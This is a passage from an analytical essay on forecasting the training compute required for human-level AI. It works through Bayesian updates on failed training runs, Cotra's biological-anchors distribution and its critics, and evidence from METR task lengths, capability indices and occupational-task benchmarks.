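Epoch entered eight years at 10¹⁷ FLOP, two at 10²³ and one at 10²⁵. With these numbers, the probability of no arrival is 0.2% if R is 10²³, 22% if it is 10²⁵, 82% if it is 10²⁸ and 95% if it is 10³⁰. The correction therefore nearly rules out the lowest of these values of R and barely changes the weight on the highest. The exponent of 0.3 controls how gradually the penalty fades, and Epoch chose it for smoothness rather than measuring it.

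Epoch made a second adjustment in the opposite direction, lowering the estimated requirements. It regarded the Direct Approach as a soft upper bound, since other ways of automating reasoning may need less compute than training models to imitate people. It therefore multiplied each requirement's distance from 10²⁵, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so 10³² became 10³⁰ and 10³⁹ became 10³⁵. This large reduction comes from a judgement about the method rather than from any training result. With both adjustments and Epoch's projections of spending, chips and algorithms, the model gave a median arrival date of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084.

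Epoch's formula can also be applied to the log-uniform prior. The table compares this version, which assumes one year at 10²⁷ FLOP, with the sharp cut-off and the other versions.

| Treatment of the failure at 10²⁷ | R below 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ to 10³⁰ | Above 10³⁰ | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cut-off | 0% | 21.4% | 78.6% | 10³⁴ |
| Sharp cut-off, 10% held back above 10⁴¹ | 0% | 18.9% | 81.1% | 10³⁴·⁹ |
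| Discount fading out by 10²⁸ | 0% | 18.5% | 81.5% | 10³⁴·³ |
| Discount fading out by 10³¹ | 0% | 9.4% | 90.6% | 10³⁵ |
| Random arrival, one year at 10²⁷ | 2.4% | 15.4% | 82.2% | 10³⁴·⁴ |

In every version except the one carried over from 2020, the next three orders of magnitude contain between 15% and 21% of the probability. The median stays within about one order of magnitude of 10³⁴ FLOP. A forecaster who knows only that 10²⁷ FLOP was not enough should still have a very wide distribution, however carefully they treat the cut-off.

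Non-arrival is also little help in choosing the upper bound. A forecaster might think 10³⁶ and 10⁴¹ equally plausible as bounds. Runs up to 10²⁷ had a 75% chance of failing under the prior that ends at 10³⁶, and an 82% chance under the prior that ends at 10⁴¹. After the failure, the 10⁴¹ bound has 52% of the weight and the 10³⁶ bound has 48%. The chance that the next three orders of magnitude are enough is then 27%, the weighted average of 21% under the 10⁴¹ prior and 33% under the 10³⁶ prior.

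The weights have to change, even if only slightly. Davidson shows why with the example of a red button that either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely gives the first press a 25% chance of making a sound. If they kept the same weights after each silent press, they would put the chance of a sound within three presses at 58%. That contradicts their belief that there is a 50% chance the button never makes a sound.

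### What the models can do

After the sharp cut-off, 14 orders of magnitude remain. For a capability update, it helps to divide them into three bands: 10²⁷ to 10³⁰, 10³⁰ to 10³⁵, and 10³⁵ to 10⁴¹. The likelihood for each band is the probability that models trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would be as capable as today's if R were in that band. Because every band is above 10²⁷, the models would have fallen short of human level in all of them, so updating on their abilities doesn't count that failure twice.

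Two forecasters can agree on the prior and on what the models can do, yet disagree about these likelihoods. In the table, one thinks today's abilities are six times as likely if R is in the lowest band as if it is in the highest, while the other thinks they are only twice as likely.

| Range of R (FLOP) | Before | Likelihood, strong evidence | After | Likelihood, weak evidence | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
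| 10²⁷ to 10³⁰ | 21% | 0.6 | 46% | 0.4 | 31% |
| 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ | 36% | 0.3 | 38% | 0.3 | 38% |
| 10³⁵ to 10⁴¹ | 43% | 0.1 | 15% | 0.2 | 31% |

The first entry in the strong-evidence column is 3/14 times 0.6, divided by 0.279, the sum of the three products. Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so values of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 would give the same answer. Equal likelihoods would leave the prior unchanged, even if the models were impressive.

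With the strong evidence, the median falls from 10³⁴ to 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP, a bigger change than any treatment of non-arrival produces. The 90th percentile falls less, from about 10³⁹·⁶ to 10³⁷·¹. With the weak evidence, the median is 10³²·⁵, the same as before accounting for the failed runs, and the 90th percentile is still about 10³⁹. A forecaster who finds today's models quite informative can therefore lower the median and still keep a long upper tail.

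Narrowing the range much further requires very strong evidence. For the lowest band to reach 50%, the evidence must be 3.7 times as likely if R is in that band as it is, on average, if R is elsewhere in the range. For the band to reach 90%, the ratio must be 33. A critic who says that current models have nearly settled the question is therefore claiming that such models would be very unlikely if R were above 10³⁰. The main question about the critics' argument is whether results from 2026 justify ratios that large.

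Counting the same evidence several times can easily produce a ratio of that size. Suppose a high score on one test is twice as likely if R is in the lowest band as if it is in the highest. Five independent scores of this kind would give a ratio of 32, moving the odds between the two bands from 2 to 1 against the lowest band to 16 to 1 in its favour. But if all five tests reward the same skill, the other four scores add little and the right ratio may be close to 2. Tests of very different abilities therefore provide more evidence than tests of similar ones.

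Capability evidence can also raise the estimate of R. In 2021, Davidson thought it should lower the near-term chances from his prior, because AI was still far from being able to run a company, write a novel or do scientific research. The size of the change would depend on how large the gap was, how fast and steadily AI would close it, and how confident the forecaster was in these judgments. He suggested that anyone sure AGI was at least five years away could simply pretend those years had already passed without it. Doing this up to 2025 reduced his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years were left. This shortcut works only when the evidence makes AGI look further away. If the models are closer to human level than expected, there are no extra years of failure to add, and the forecaster has to estimate likelihoods.

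### When several skills are missing

Human-level work takes many skills, and current models have some and lack others, but the bands represent human-level AI as a single ability with a single threshold. If each missing skill appears once training compute passes a threshold for that skill, R is the highest of those thresholds, because human-level AI needs all the skills.

Suppose r skills are missing. Let each have a threshold that is log-uniform over the 14 orders from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹, and let the thresholds be independent, so that learning one says nothing about the others. For 10ᶜ FLOP to be enough, every threshold must be below it, so

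P(R ≤ 10ᶜ) = ((c − 27)/14)ʳ

| Missing skills | Chance that three more orders are enough | Median R (FLOP) | Chance that R is in the top three orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 10³⁴ | 21% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 10³⁶·⁹ | 38% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 10³⁸·¹ | 51% |

Log-uniform priors for each missing skill therefore produce a prior for human-level AI that is tilted towards the top of the range, heavily so if three skills are missing. The forecaster has to decide whether the prior for each skill or the prior for human-level AI should express ignorance of scale.

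The calculation can also start from R. If R is log-uniform and depends on three independent skills with identical distributions, each skill must have a 60% chance of arriving within three orders of magnitude, because 0.6 cubed is about 21%, the chance for R. With two skills, each must have a 46% chance. So a forecaster who keeps a flat prior for human-level AI while believing that several unrelated skills are missing must be rather optimistic about each one.

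Davidson found a similar effect when he counted years instead of compute. He applied Laplace's rule to each unsolved part of AGI and assumed that researchers had worked on all of them since 1956. With one part left, the chance of AGI by 2036 stayed at 20%. With two it was 4%, and with three it was 0.8%. The chance by 2120 fell less sharply, from 61% with one part left to 22% with three.

These low figures apply only if the forecaster knows how many skills are missing. Suppose human-level AI needs three skills, each with an independent log-uniform threshold from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, and the forecaster knows only that models trained with 10²⁷ FLOP fall short of human level. The models may lack one, two or all three skills, and the chance that 10³⁰ FLOP is enough is 3.9%. If capability evidence shows that the models have already mastered two of the skills, the chance rises to 21%. If it shows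 that they have mastered none, the chance falls to 1%.

If the skills needed for AGI are independent, success with some is no evidence of how hard the others are. Davidson called the independence assumption aggressive because it implies that if AGI had 1,000 parts and researchers had finished 997, those successes would not make the last three look any easier. In practice, people would probably take 997 successes as a sign that the methods work and that the rest will follow.

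At the opposite extreme, all the missing skills share one threshold. Then reaching three of them takes no more compute than reaching one, and the chance that three more orders of magnitude of compute are enough stays at 21%. This could happen if the skills all depend on the same underlying ability, such as learning from long experience. Not every skill that human-level work requires can share a threshold, because today's models already have some of those skills without the others. The remaining skills still could, and which skills remain matters a great deal to defenders of a wide range.

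If three skills are missing, a forecaster who gives the two extremes equal weight can average 21% and 1% to get 11%. Further failures would shift weight towards separate, independent thresholds. If developers reached 10³⁰ FLOP without success, that weight would rise from 50% to 56%, because failure at that scale would be almost certain if the thresholds were separate and somewhat less likely if they were shared.

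The number of missing skills can also offset the effect of strong evidence. Suppose the strong evidence in the band example applies to each missing skill separately, so each has a 46% chance of arriving by 10³⁰ FLOP. If the skills share a threshold, the chance of human-level AI by that point is also 46%. If two skills are missing and their thresholds are independent, the chance is 21%, the same as when the forecaster considered only the failed runs. With three independent thresholds, it is 10%.

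## What happened to Cotra's 2020 distribution

The examples of updating so far used made-up likelihoods. Cotra's 2020 distribution for the compute requirement is a real case. It is broad and unusually well documented, and forecasters can now compare it with six years of data.

### Six anchors

Cotra used six biological anchors to estimate the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and gave each a weight.

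Three of them assume an ordinary neural network about as powerful as a brain. Cotra put the brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and gave the model ten times as much, because she thought network designs were still less efficient than nature's. Judging by existing networks, such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Its training compute is then

training compute = F × H × D

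where F is the 10¹⁶ FLOP the model uses per second of experience, D is the number of training examples, and H is the effective horizon, or the seconds of experience in each example. Cotra assumed that D grows as the parameter count to the power 0.8.

Cotra was least sure about the horizon length, H, and she and Kokotajlo later disagreed about it. If a model has to learn unfamiliar skills over months, as people do, each training example might have to last for months. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible, and divided the range into short horizons (up to 17 minutes), medium ones (up to about 12 days) and long ones (up to 32 years). With a horizon of 32 seconds, the middle of the short range, and about 3 × 10¹³ examples, the formula gives 10³¹ FLOP. The median is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP for medium horizons and 10³⁸ FLOP for long ones.

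The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but cuts the parameter count to 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome, because evolution selected among compact genomes rather than all possible brains. This gives a median of 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra was sceptical because, by her estimate, if so few parameters were enough, it would have cost only about $2 million to train a model comparable to a mouse to learn new video games, and nobody had managed to do this.

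The lifetime anchor starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP a brain performs in about thirty years. Cotra set its median a thousand times higher, partly because AI systems needed far more experience than people. AlphaStar, for example, had trained on 10,000 human lifetimes of experience. Cotra then lowered the probability that runs companies could already afford would be enough, which raised the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

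For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's, performing 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor* reached a similar figure, about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, from the solar energy reaching the Earth and the rate at which human bodies turn energy into computation. One critic estimated that simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

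| Anchor | Median with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra set the weights by judgement. She put the chance that the evolution anchor or something requiring less compute would work at 90%. One reason was that AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than a second of evolution, but produced abilities far beyond those of a primitive jellyfish. She put the chance for the long-horizon network or something requiring less compute at 80%, though she could see how someone might say a third. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected researchers to find ways to train long-term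 skills on shorter tasks.

### Broad, but not flat

The mixture is extremely wide. Matthew Barnett's *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) described it as giving non-negligible probability to requirements from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. But it is not log-uniform, because the anchors overlap in the middle of the range.

A rough reconstruction of Cotra's distribution treats each anchor as a bell curve around its median, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The mixture then puts 50% of its probability below 10³⁵ FLOP, which agrees with Cotra's own figure. The flat distribution in the table has the same probability above 10⁴² FLOP as the mixture but spreads the rest evenly.

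| Requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Cotra's mixture, reconstructed | Flat distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²⁴ | 1% | 0% |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ | 3% | 14% |
| 10²⁷ to 10³⁰ | 10% | 14% |
| 10³⁰ to 10³³ | 20% | 14% |
| 10³³ to 10³⁶ | 23% | 14% |
| 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ | 18% | 14% |
| 10³⁹ to 10⁴² | 10% | 14% |
| Above 10⁴² | 15% | 15% |

Cotra's model does use log-uniform distributions for some of its parts. She spread the short horizon evenly over the three orders of magnitude from 1 to 1,000 seconds, and treated the other horizons in much the same way. The hump in the overall distribution comes from how she weighted the anchors, especially the 30% weight she gave to a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days.

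If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so developers have now covered the range up to roughly 10³⁰ without reaching human-level AI. Ruling out that range removes 14% of the probability from Cotra's mixture and 28% from the flat distribution, so a forecaster with Cotra's distribution should have been less surprised by the failure so far. The chance that the next three orders of magnitude will be enough is now 23% under Cotra's mixture and 20% under the flat distribution. If those failed too, the chances for the following three would be 35% and 24%. A forecaster with Cotra's distribution should therefore expect success more strongly as compute approaches the hump.

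### Barnett, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky

To turn the compute requirement into a date, Cotra had to forecast chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress. She used a single number for each, so Barnett objected that the final forecast left out her uncertainty about them. Before 2020 he had thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and he saw little in the model to narrow that range.

Barnett also thought Cotra's numbers were too optimistic. She assumed the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, while he expected the recent pace of three to four years to continue or slow down, and he suggested similar caution about algorithms. A commenter pointed out that extra uncertainty should raise the probability of early arrival as well as late arrival. Epoch AI's measurements since 2023 show prices halving about every 1.7 years. Barnett was right about the missing uncertainty, but Cotra's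 numbers turned out to be too pessimistic.

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) rejected the biological starting point. He dismissed evolution's computation as irrelevant and expected researchers to find new methods whose compute needs would have no fixed relation to a brain's. Karnofsky answered that the anchors are useful as limits. This is also the theme of his *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he agreed with most of the specific criticisms.

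That defence works for the evolution anchor. But Cotra puts 65% of her weight on the three neural-network anchors, which extrapolate from existing methods. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, pointed out in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay that these anchors are no guide if those methods stall and different ones replace them.

Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's technical advisers, compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship, with a modern one. Modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computation, and modern hardware could have done it at less than a thousandth of the cost, so by this measure hardware had contributed more. But for matching the play of 2015, software looked far more important, because nobody could realistically scale the old programs up that far. Cotra's question may have the same problem.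 Estimating how much compute human-level AI would take with 2020 algorithms is useful only if those algorithms could reach it at all, and the 10% she assigned to requirements beyond every anchor is a small allowance for the possibility that they couldn't.

### What Cotra changed in 2022 and 2023

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra revised several inputs, most importantly the target. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon develop AI that could do the rest. A narrower job should need a smaller model and shorter training tasks. This lowers the compute needed for transformative AI, but it is much weaker evidence about R for human-level AI, because it changes the milestone.

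She also gave more weight to short horizons because she had decided that the first transformative systems might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, at least if their job was AI research. She had seen little evidence that training models to have this ability took less compute than before. To represent systems without it, she added an explicit anchor called "GPT-N", a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second. Replacing 32 seconds with one second in her formula reduces the requirement from 10³¹ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

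Even a drastic shift of this kind would have preserved much of the distribution's width. If Cotra had moved all the weight on medium and long horizons (45% of the total) to the original short-horizon anchor, the median in the reconstruction would have fallen from 10³⁵ to about 10³² FLOP, but a fifth of the weight would still have been on the evolution anchor or beyond.

Cotra also revised her assumptions about the supply of compute. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Where she had previously extended past trends, she now wanted to model how AI's commercial success would attract more research money and how AI would speed up research. The continued success of larger models changed her view only a little, because she had already given an 80% chance that scaling 2020 methods would work.

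One finding implied a higher estimate instead. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling law, which implied that training data should grow in proportion to the parameter count, rather than to its 0.8 power as Cotra had assumed. A model of fixed, brain-like size would therefore need more data and more compute. A commenter asked how discovering a more efficient training recipe could make AI harder to build when the old one still worked as well as before. The objection is sound, because R is a minimum and a new option can't raise it. Cotra's estimate could rise only because she based the model's size on the brain and then estimated the compute needed to train a model of that size optimally.

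By her 2023 debate with Erdil and Kokotajlo, Cotra saw large language models plus tinkering as the default path to transformative AI. Her forecast had come to depend less on comparisons with the brain than on the systems developers were already building.

### Two possible errors

Cotra's original median date, in the early 2050s, now looks late to many forecasters. Either she overestimated the compute required or effective compute grew faster than she expected. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander mainly blames the faster growth. He draws on John Crox's 2025 review of a later model by Davidson that had similar inputs.

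Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Using Epoch AI's data and projections, Crox estimated 10.7-fold growth, which comes from multiplying a factor of 3.6 for more computation by 3.0 for better algorithms. Cotra had expected a factor of only about 1.3 from algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, this underestimate accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between the two growth rates. Computation accounts for the rest, and its contribution would be larger at the fivefold annual rate Epoch AI gives for frontier language models.

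Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that a 2019 image classifier matched AlexNet's performance with 44 times less training compute, so the compute needed had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow test like this one, while nobody could yet do so for transformative AI.

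Cotra's caution explains about a third of the error in her estimate of algorithmic progress. Even if the compute needed for a task halved every 16 months, progress would be only 1.7-fold a year. The larger problem was that she measured progress by the compute needed to match AlexNet, which was an easy task by 2019. Alexander reports that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for language models, which range from about threefold to fourfold a year. Cotra also expected the gains to run out, and allowed the medium-horizon anchor only three orders of magnitude of improvement by 2100. Threefold annual progress would nearly reach that limit in six years.

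In 2020 the largest training runs used about 10²³ FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude less than Cotra's median requirement of 10³⁵. Closing that gap takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. To get a 12-year wait at the slower rate, Cotra would have had to lower the requirement to 3 × 10²⁹. When Crox put the new growth figures into Davidson's model, the model's estimate for AGI moved to 2030. Early arrival of AGI would therefore not be enough to show that the requirement was too high.

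*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) blames the forecast's error on the estimate of required compute. It argues that this estimate was the hard part, and that Kokotajlo's forecasts did better because he kept the model's structure but used his own estimates of the compute needed. The post also objects to averaging the anchors. Rough estimates work well when each factor is off by about two, since five independent errors of that size typically combine to a factor of less than five, but averaging can't fix an anchor based on unsound reasoning. The post's example is the evolution anchor, where tiny worms account for most of the computation. Alexander had already argued that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the medium-horizon network hardly changes the forecast. That makes the evolution anchor unimportant to the median but doesn't justify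 the upper tail, which comes largely from the anchors he was willing to drop.

No one can yet measure the error in the compute requirement, because no one has trained a human-level system. The closest evidence is about the horizon. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that agents can complete. Alexander argues that we can rule out the anchor based on seconds, because AI can now do tasks lasting hours and still falls short of AGI.

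A model that can do long tasks does not necessarily need to learn from long examples. Cotra's short-horizon anchor assumed that skills learned from short examples would carry over to long tasks. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next token can now work for hours, which is evidence for that assumption. Compute has also not passed the anchor's range, since the largest runs are equivalent to about 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020 terms, an order of magnitude below its median. The results so far favour moving weight from the long-horizon anchor to the short-horizon one. That would mean Cotra overestimated the compute requirement as well as underestimating the rate of algorithmic progress, though only the second error has been measured directly.

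Yudkowsky's prediction has a mixed record. Alexander sees no change of method since 2020 large enough to undermine Cotra's model, but credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI sooner than Cotra did. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* counts reasoning models as such a change, because more compute improves them when they answer as well as during training. A commenter there replied that using more compute to answer soon costs more than hiring people, so most gains must still come from training.

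A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had determined the late date in advance, and that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the result respectable. As evidence, the commenter quoted her remark that the 2022 changes came mostly from thinking and talking with people, not from events. Alexander looked into this and became less convinced, because the study by Hernandez and Brown was almost the only one available to her. The commenter replied that the 2022 update contained about five other ways to reach an earlier date. Kokotajlo put his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of around 2030. The suspicion cannot be tested, but the range of answers shows that the model's structure did little to constrain them.

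### Cotra's view in 2026

Cotra now works at METR and bases her near-term forecasts on what AI agents can do. In January 2026 the best model measured, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person about five hours. She guessed that this task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra called her January forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours.

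Cotra also argued that few jobs inherently take a year. A large software project may consist of tasks that each take a few weeks, which a team of AI agents could divide among themselves. She doubted this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it. Still, the argument weakens one reason for her old long-horizon anchor, which assumed that a transformative model would need to practice tasks lasting months or years.

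In March, Cotra estimated about a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026, and thought it much more likely within three to five years. She wrote that AI would still need better research judgement and creativity, but that she no longer saw a solid trend that ruled it out. She told 80,000 Hours that she expected AI to beat the top human experts at every task they can do remotely, probably in the early 2030s.

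## The argument that current models narrow the range

By 2026 Cotra was forecasting mainly from what existing models could do. Critics of the broad prior use the same evidence to argue that R can't be very far above today's largest training runs. Their argument makes four claims, the last of which should follow from the other three:

1. Models' abilities rise regularly with effective compute.
2. The tests of those abilities track what human-level work needs.
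3. On those tests, human level is only a few steps away, each about as large as the steps developers have already taken.
4. A requirement ten or more orders of magnitude above today's runs is therefore improbable.

### Counting steps in 2023

Two early versions of the argument appear in the debate *AI Timelines*. GPT-4 was eight months old at the time, and Kokotajlo thought it was already pretty good at coding. He doubted that it would take ten more years and four more orders of magnitude of training compute to get from GPT-4 to a system equal to a remote OpenAI engineer who thinks at ten times human speed.

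Cotra preferred to measure the remaining gap in half-version jumps between GPT models. She said that four orders of magnitude were less than two full GPT generations, so the system would arrive before GPT-6. A gap of that size seemed roughly right to her. Since 2020 she had repeatedly expected impressive laboratory results to produce economic value sooner than they did. Kokotajlo interpreted the same record differently. He thought the models were capable enough, and that building products around them simply took time and tedious work.

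Erdil expected the largest training runs to reach 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP within five to ten years. He doubted that even 10³⁰ FLOP would produce systems that could replace people at most or all tasks in the economy.

Cotra suspected that each half-generation, the unit she used, had taken more compute and also hard work on model design, on spreading training across many chips, and on post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful product. Half-generations can therefore be converted into compute only if someone can separate compute's contribution from the rest.

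### Ability against compute

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a reason to expect METR's task length at a 50% success rate to rise predictably with compute. Suppose a task has n independent steps and the model gets each one wrong with probability ε. The model completes the task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which equals one half when n ≈ 0.69/ε. A model that errs on 1% of steps therefore succeeds half the time on tasks of about 69 steps, and one that errs on 0.1% succeeds half the time on tasks of about 690. Error rates typically fall as a power of compute, so task length should rise as a power of compute.

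The cleanest test of this compares models that share algorithms but differ in compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) did this with two openly available model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied task length by about 2.8, an exponent of 0.454. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, over about four orders of magnitude. Correcting for models with an inefficient balance of size and data raised this to 95%.

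The data are limited, however. Whitfill and colleagues inferred the task lengths for Qwen models from benchmark scores, and measured those for Llama models less carefully than METR usually does. The trend also levelled off towards the top, and a curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better than a straight line.

The relationship between compute and task length is looser across developers and years. A forum analysis, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, combined METR's task lengths with Epoch AI's compute estimates and found an exponent of 0.694, or a fivefold increase in task length for each tenfold increase in compute. Compute explained 73% of the variation. Release date explained more, probably because newer models get more out of the same compute. Qwen2 72B, for example, took roughly as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but could do much longer tasks.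 One commenter pointed out that the sample contained only frontier models, and that compute would probably have explained more in a sample of well-designed models of many sizes. With only four GPT models, the fit was much tighter, and task length increased 3.2-fold for each tenfold increase in compute.

The pooled line has since turned out too low. It passes through 2.5 months at 10³¹ FLOP, which implies about three hours at 10²⁷, counting a month as 720 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released months before Astra, was about 12 hours.

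Epoch AI's Capabilities Index draws on a wider set of tests. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks to a single scale. A model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as its capability increases, reaching 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The fit uses no information about compute or release dates, so it does not assume that capability is related to either. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

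Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of compute from three generations of Llama models. On the index's scale, their estimates range from 6.6 to 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an average of 9.2. Scores that Epoch AI published in August 2026 can be used to check this with Llama 3.1, whose three sizes were trained on the same text, so their compute is proportional to their size. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters added 10 points, or 11 per tenfold increase. Going from 70 billion to 405 billion added 3.5 points, or fewer than 5 per tenfold increase. Each score is uncertain by several points, but the slowdown matches the levelling-off in task length.

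At the frontier, raw compute predicts much less:

| System | Release | Training compute (power of ten) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 25.3 | 126 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 25.8 | 138 |
| Grok 3 | April 2025 | 26.7 | 139 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 26.7 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | below 25.8 | 150 |

Grok 3 used seven times as much compute as GPT-4.5 and scored one point more, while Grok 4 scored eight points more than Grok 3 with little extra compute. GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4 with less than half an order of magnitude more compute. At the average Llama slope, that gain would have taken 2.6 orders of magnitude. Denain (2025) notes in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that such trends also leave out many of the best models because nobody has published an estimate of their compute. A reply in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing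 the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* makes the same point about closed models, especially recent ones.

Effective compute is supposed to close these gaps, but both studies estimate algorithmic progress as whatever improvement raw compute fails to explain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold progress a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. Ho and colleagues estimate sixfold, with a range from no progress to 50-fold depending on the Llama generation. If a model does better than its raw compute predicts, the method assigns it enough extra effective compute to account for the difference. The claim that ability rises regularly with effective compute is therefore true partly because of how effective compute is calculated.

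*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* reports still higher rates for a related measure, the least compute that anyone has needed to reach a given benchmark score. That minimum fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. The yearly factor for individual score levels ranged from 2 to 30,000, which one critic took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. Followers can also copy a leader or train on its outputs, so this rate overstates how much the leader itself gains from better algorithms.

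Progress over time has been steadier, but it has sped up. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the longest task length doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days since 2023. The paper estimates that software accounts for 46% of that growth, with a range of 31% to 71%. Epoch AI finds that the top index score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

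So developers who scale up one recipe can expect a fairly regular gain, at least over the four orders of magnitude that the data cover. That supports the critics' first claim, which has to hold for fixed algorithms because R refers to the algorithms of a fixed year. But the slope comes from Llama and Qwen models far below today's frontier, and nobody outside the companies has measured it for the recipes of 2026.

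### Do the tests track work?

A single scale makes sense only if different tests measure much the same thing, and they largely do. Ho and colleagues found that a model's place on their scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's task length. The exceptions look like specialisation, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that uses images. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used factor analysis, which looks for common causes behind correlated scores, and found that one factor was enough. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so a common factor might partly reflect when models were released. The study therefore also adjusts for release date and training compute. Its tests of whether economic benchmarks are valid gave conflicting answers, depending on whether they examined the structure of the scores or their predictive power.

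None of this shows that the tests resemble jobs. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to find out, in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They started with the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks and used GPT-4 to select those where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. They turned these into specific assignments, gave them to more than 40 models, and asked people experienced in the job to rate the answers. Their preliminary results cover more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings.

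Raters scored each answer on a nine-point scale for how a manager would see the work. An answer succeeded if it scored at least 7, meaning it was minimally sufficient without edits. The models succeeded about 60% of the time, ranging from 47% in legal work to 73% for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) by 0.31, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to 52%. When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's software tasks, they found that the same increase lowered the log-odds by 1.08, enough to reduce 60% to 34%. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed this result. Mertens and colleagues call METR's pattern a "crashing wave", in which models go quickly from failing to succeeding at tasks of a given length,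 and their own a "rising tide", in which success improves gradually at all lengths.

The results support the critics in one important way. Models do well on a broad range of office tasks in addition to software and mathematics, and are improving fast. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on three- to four-hour tasks rose from about 50% to 65%. The newest models in the study were from the GPT-5 generation, so the current figure is probably higher.

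But the results also make task length a poor measure of how far models are from human level. On a curve this flat, raising success from 65% to 95% on tasks of a given length is equivalent to handling tasks 7.5 orders of magnitude longer at the same success rate. On METR's steeper curve, it is equivalent to about two orders of magnitude. A forecaster who extrapolates task length at 50% success could therefore conclude that models are almost ready for a job they still fail at far too often.

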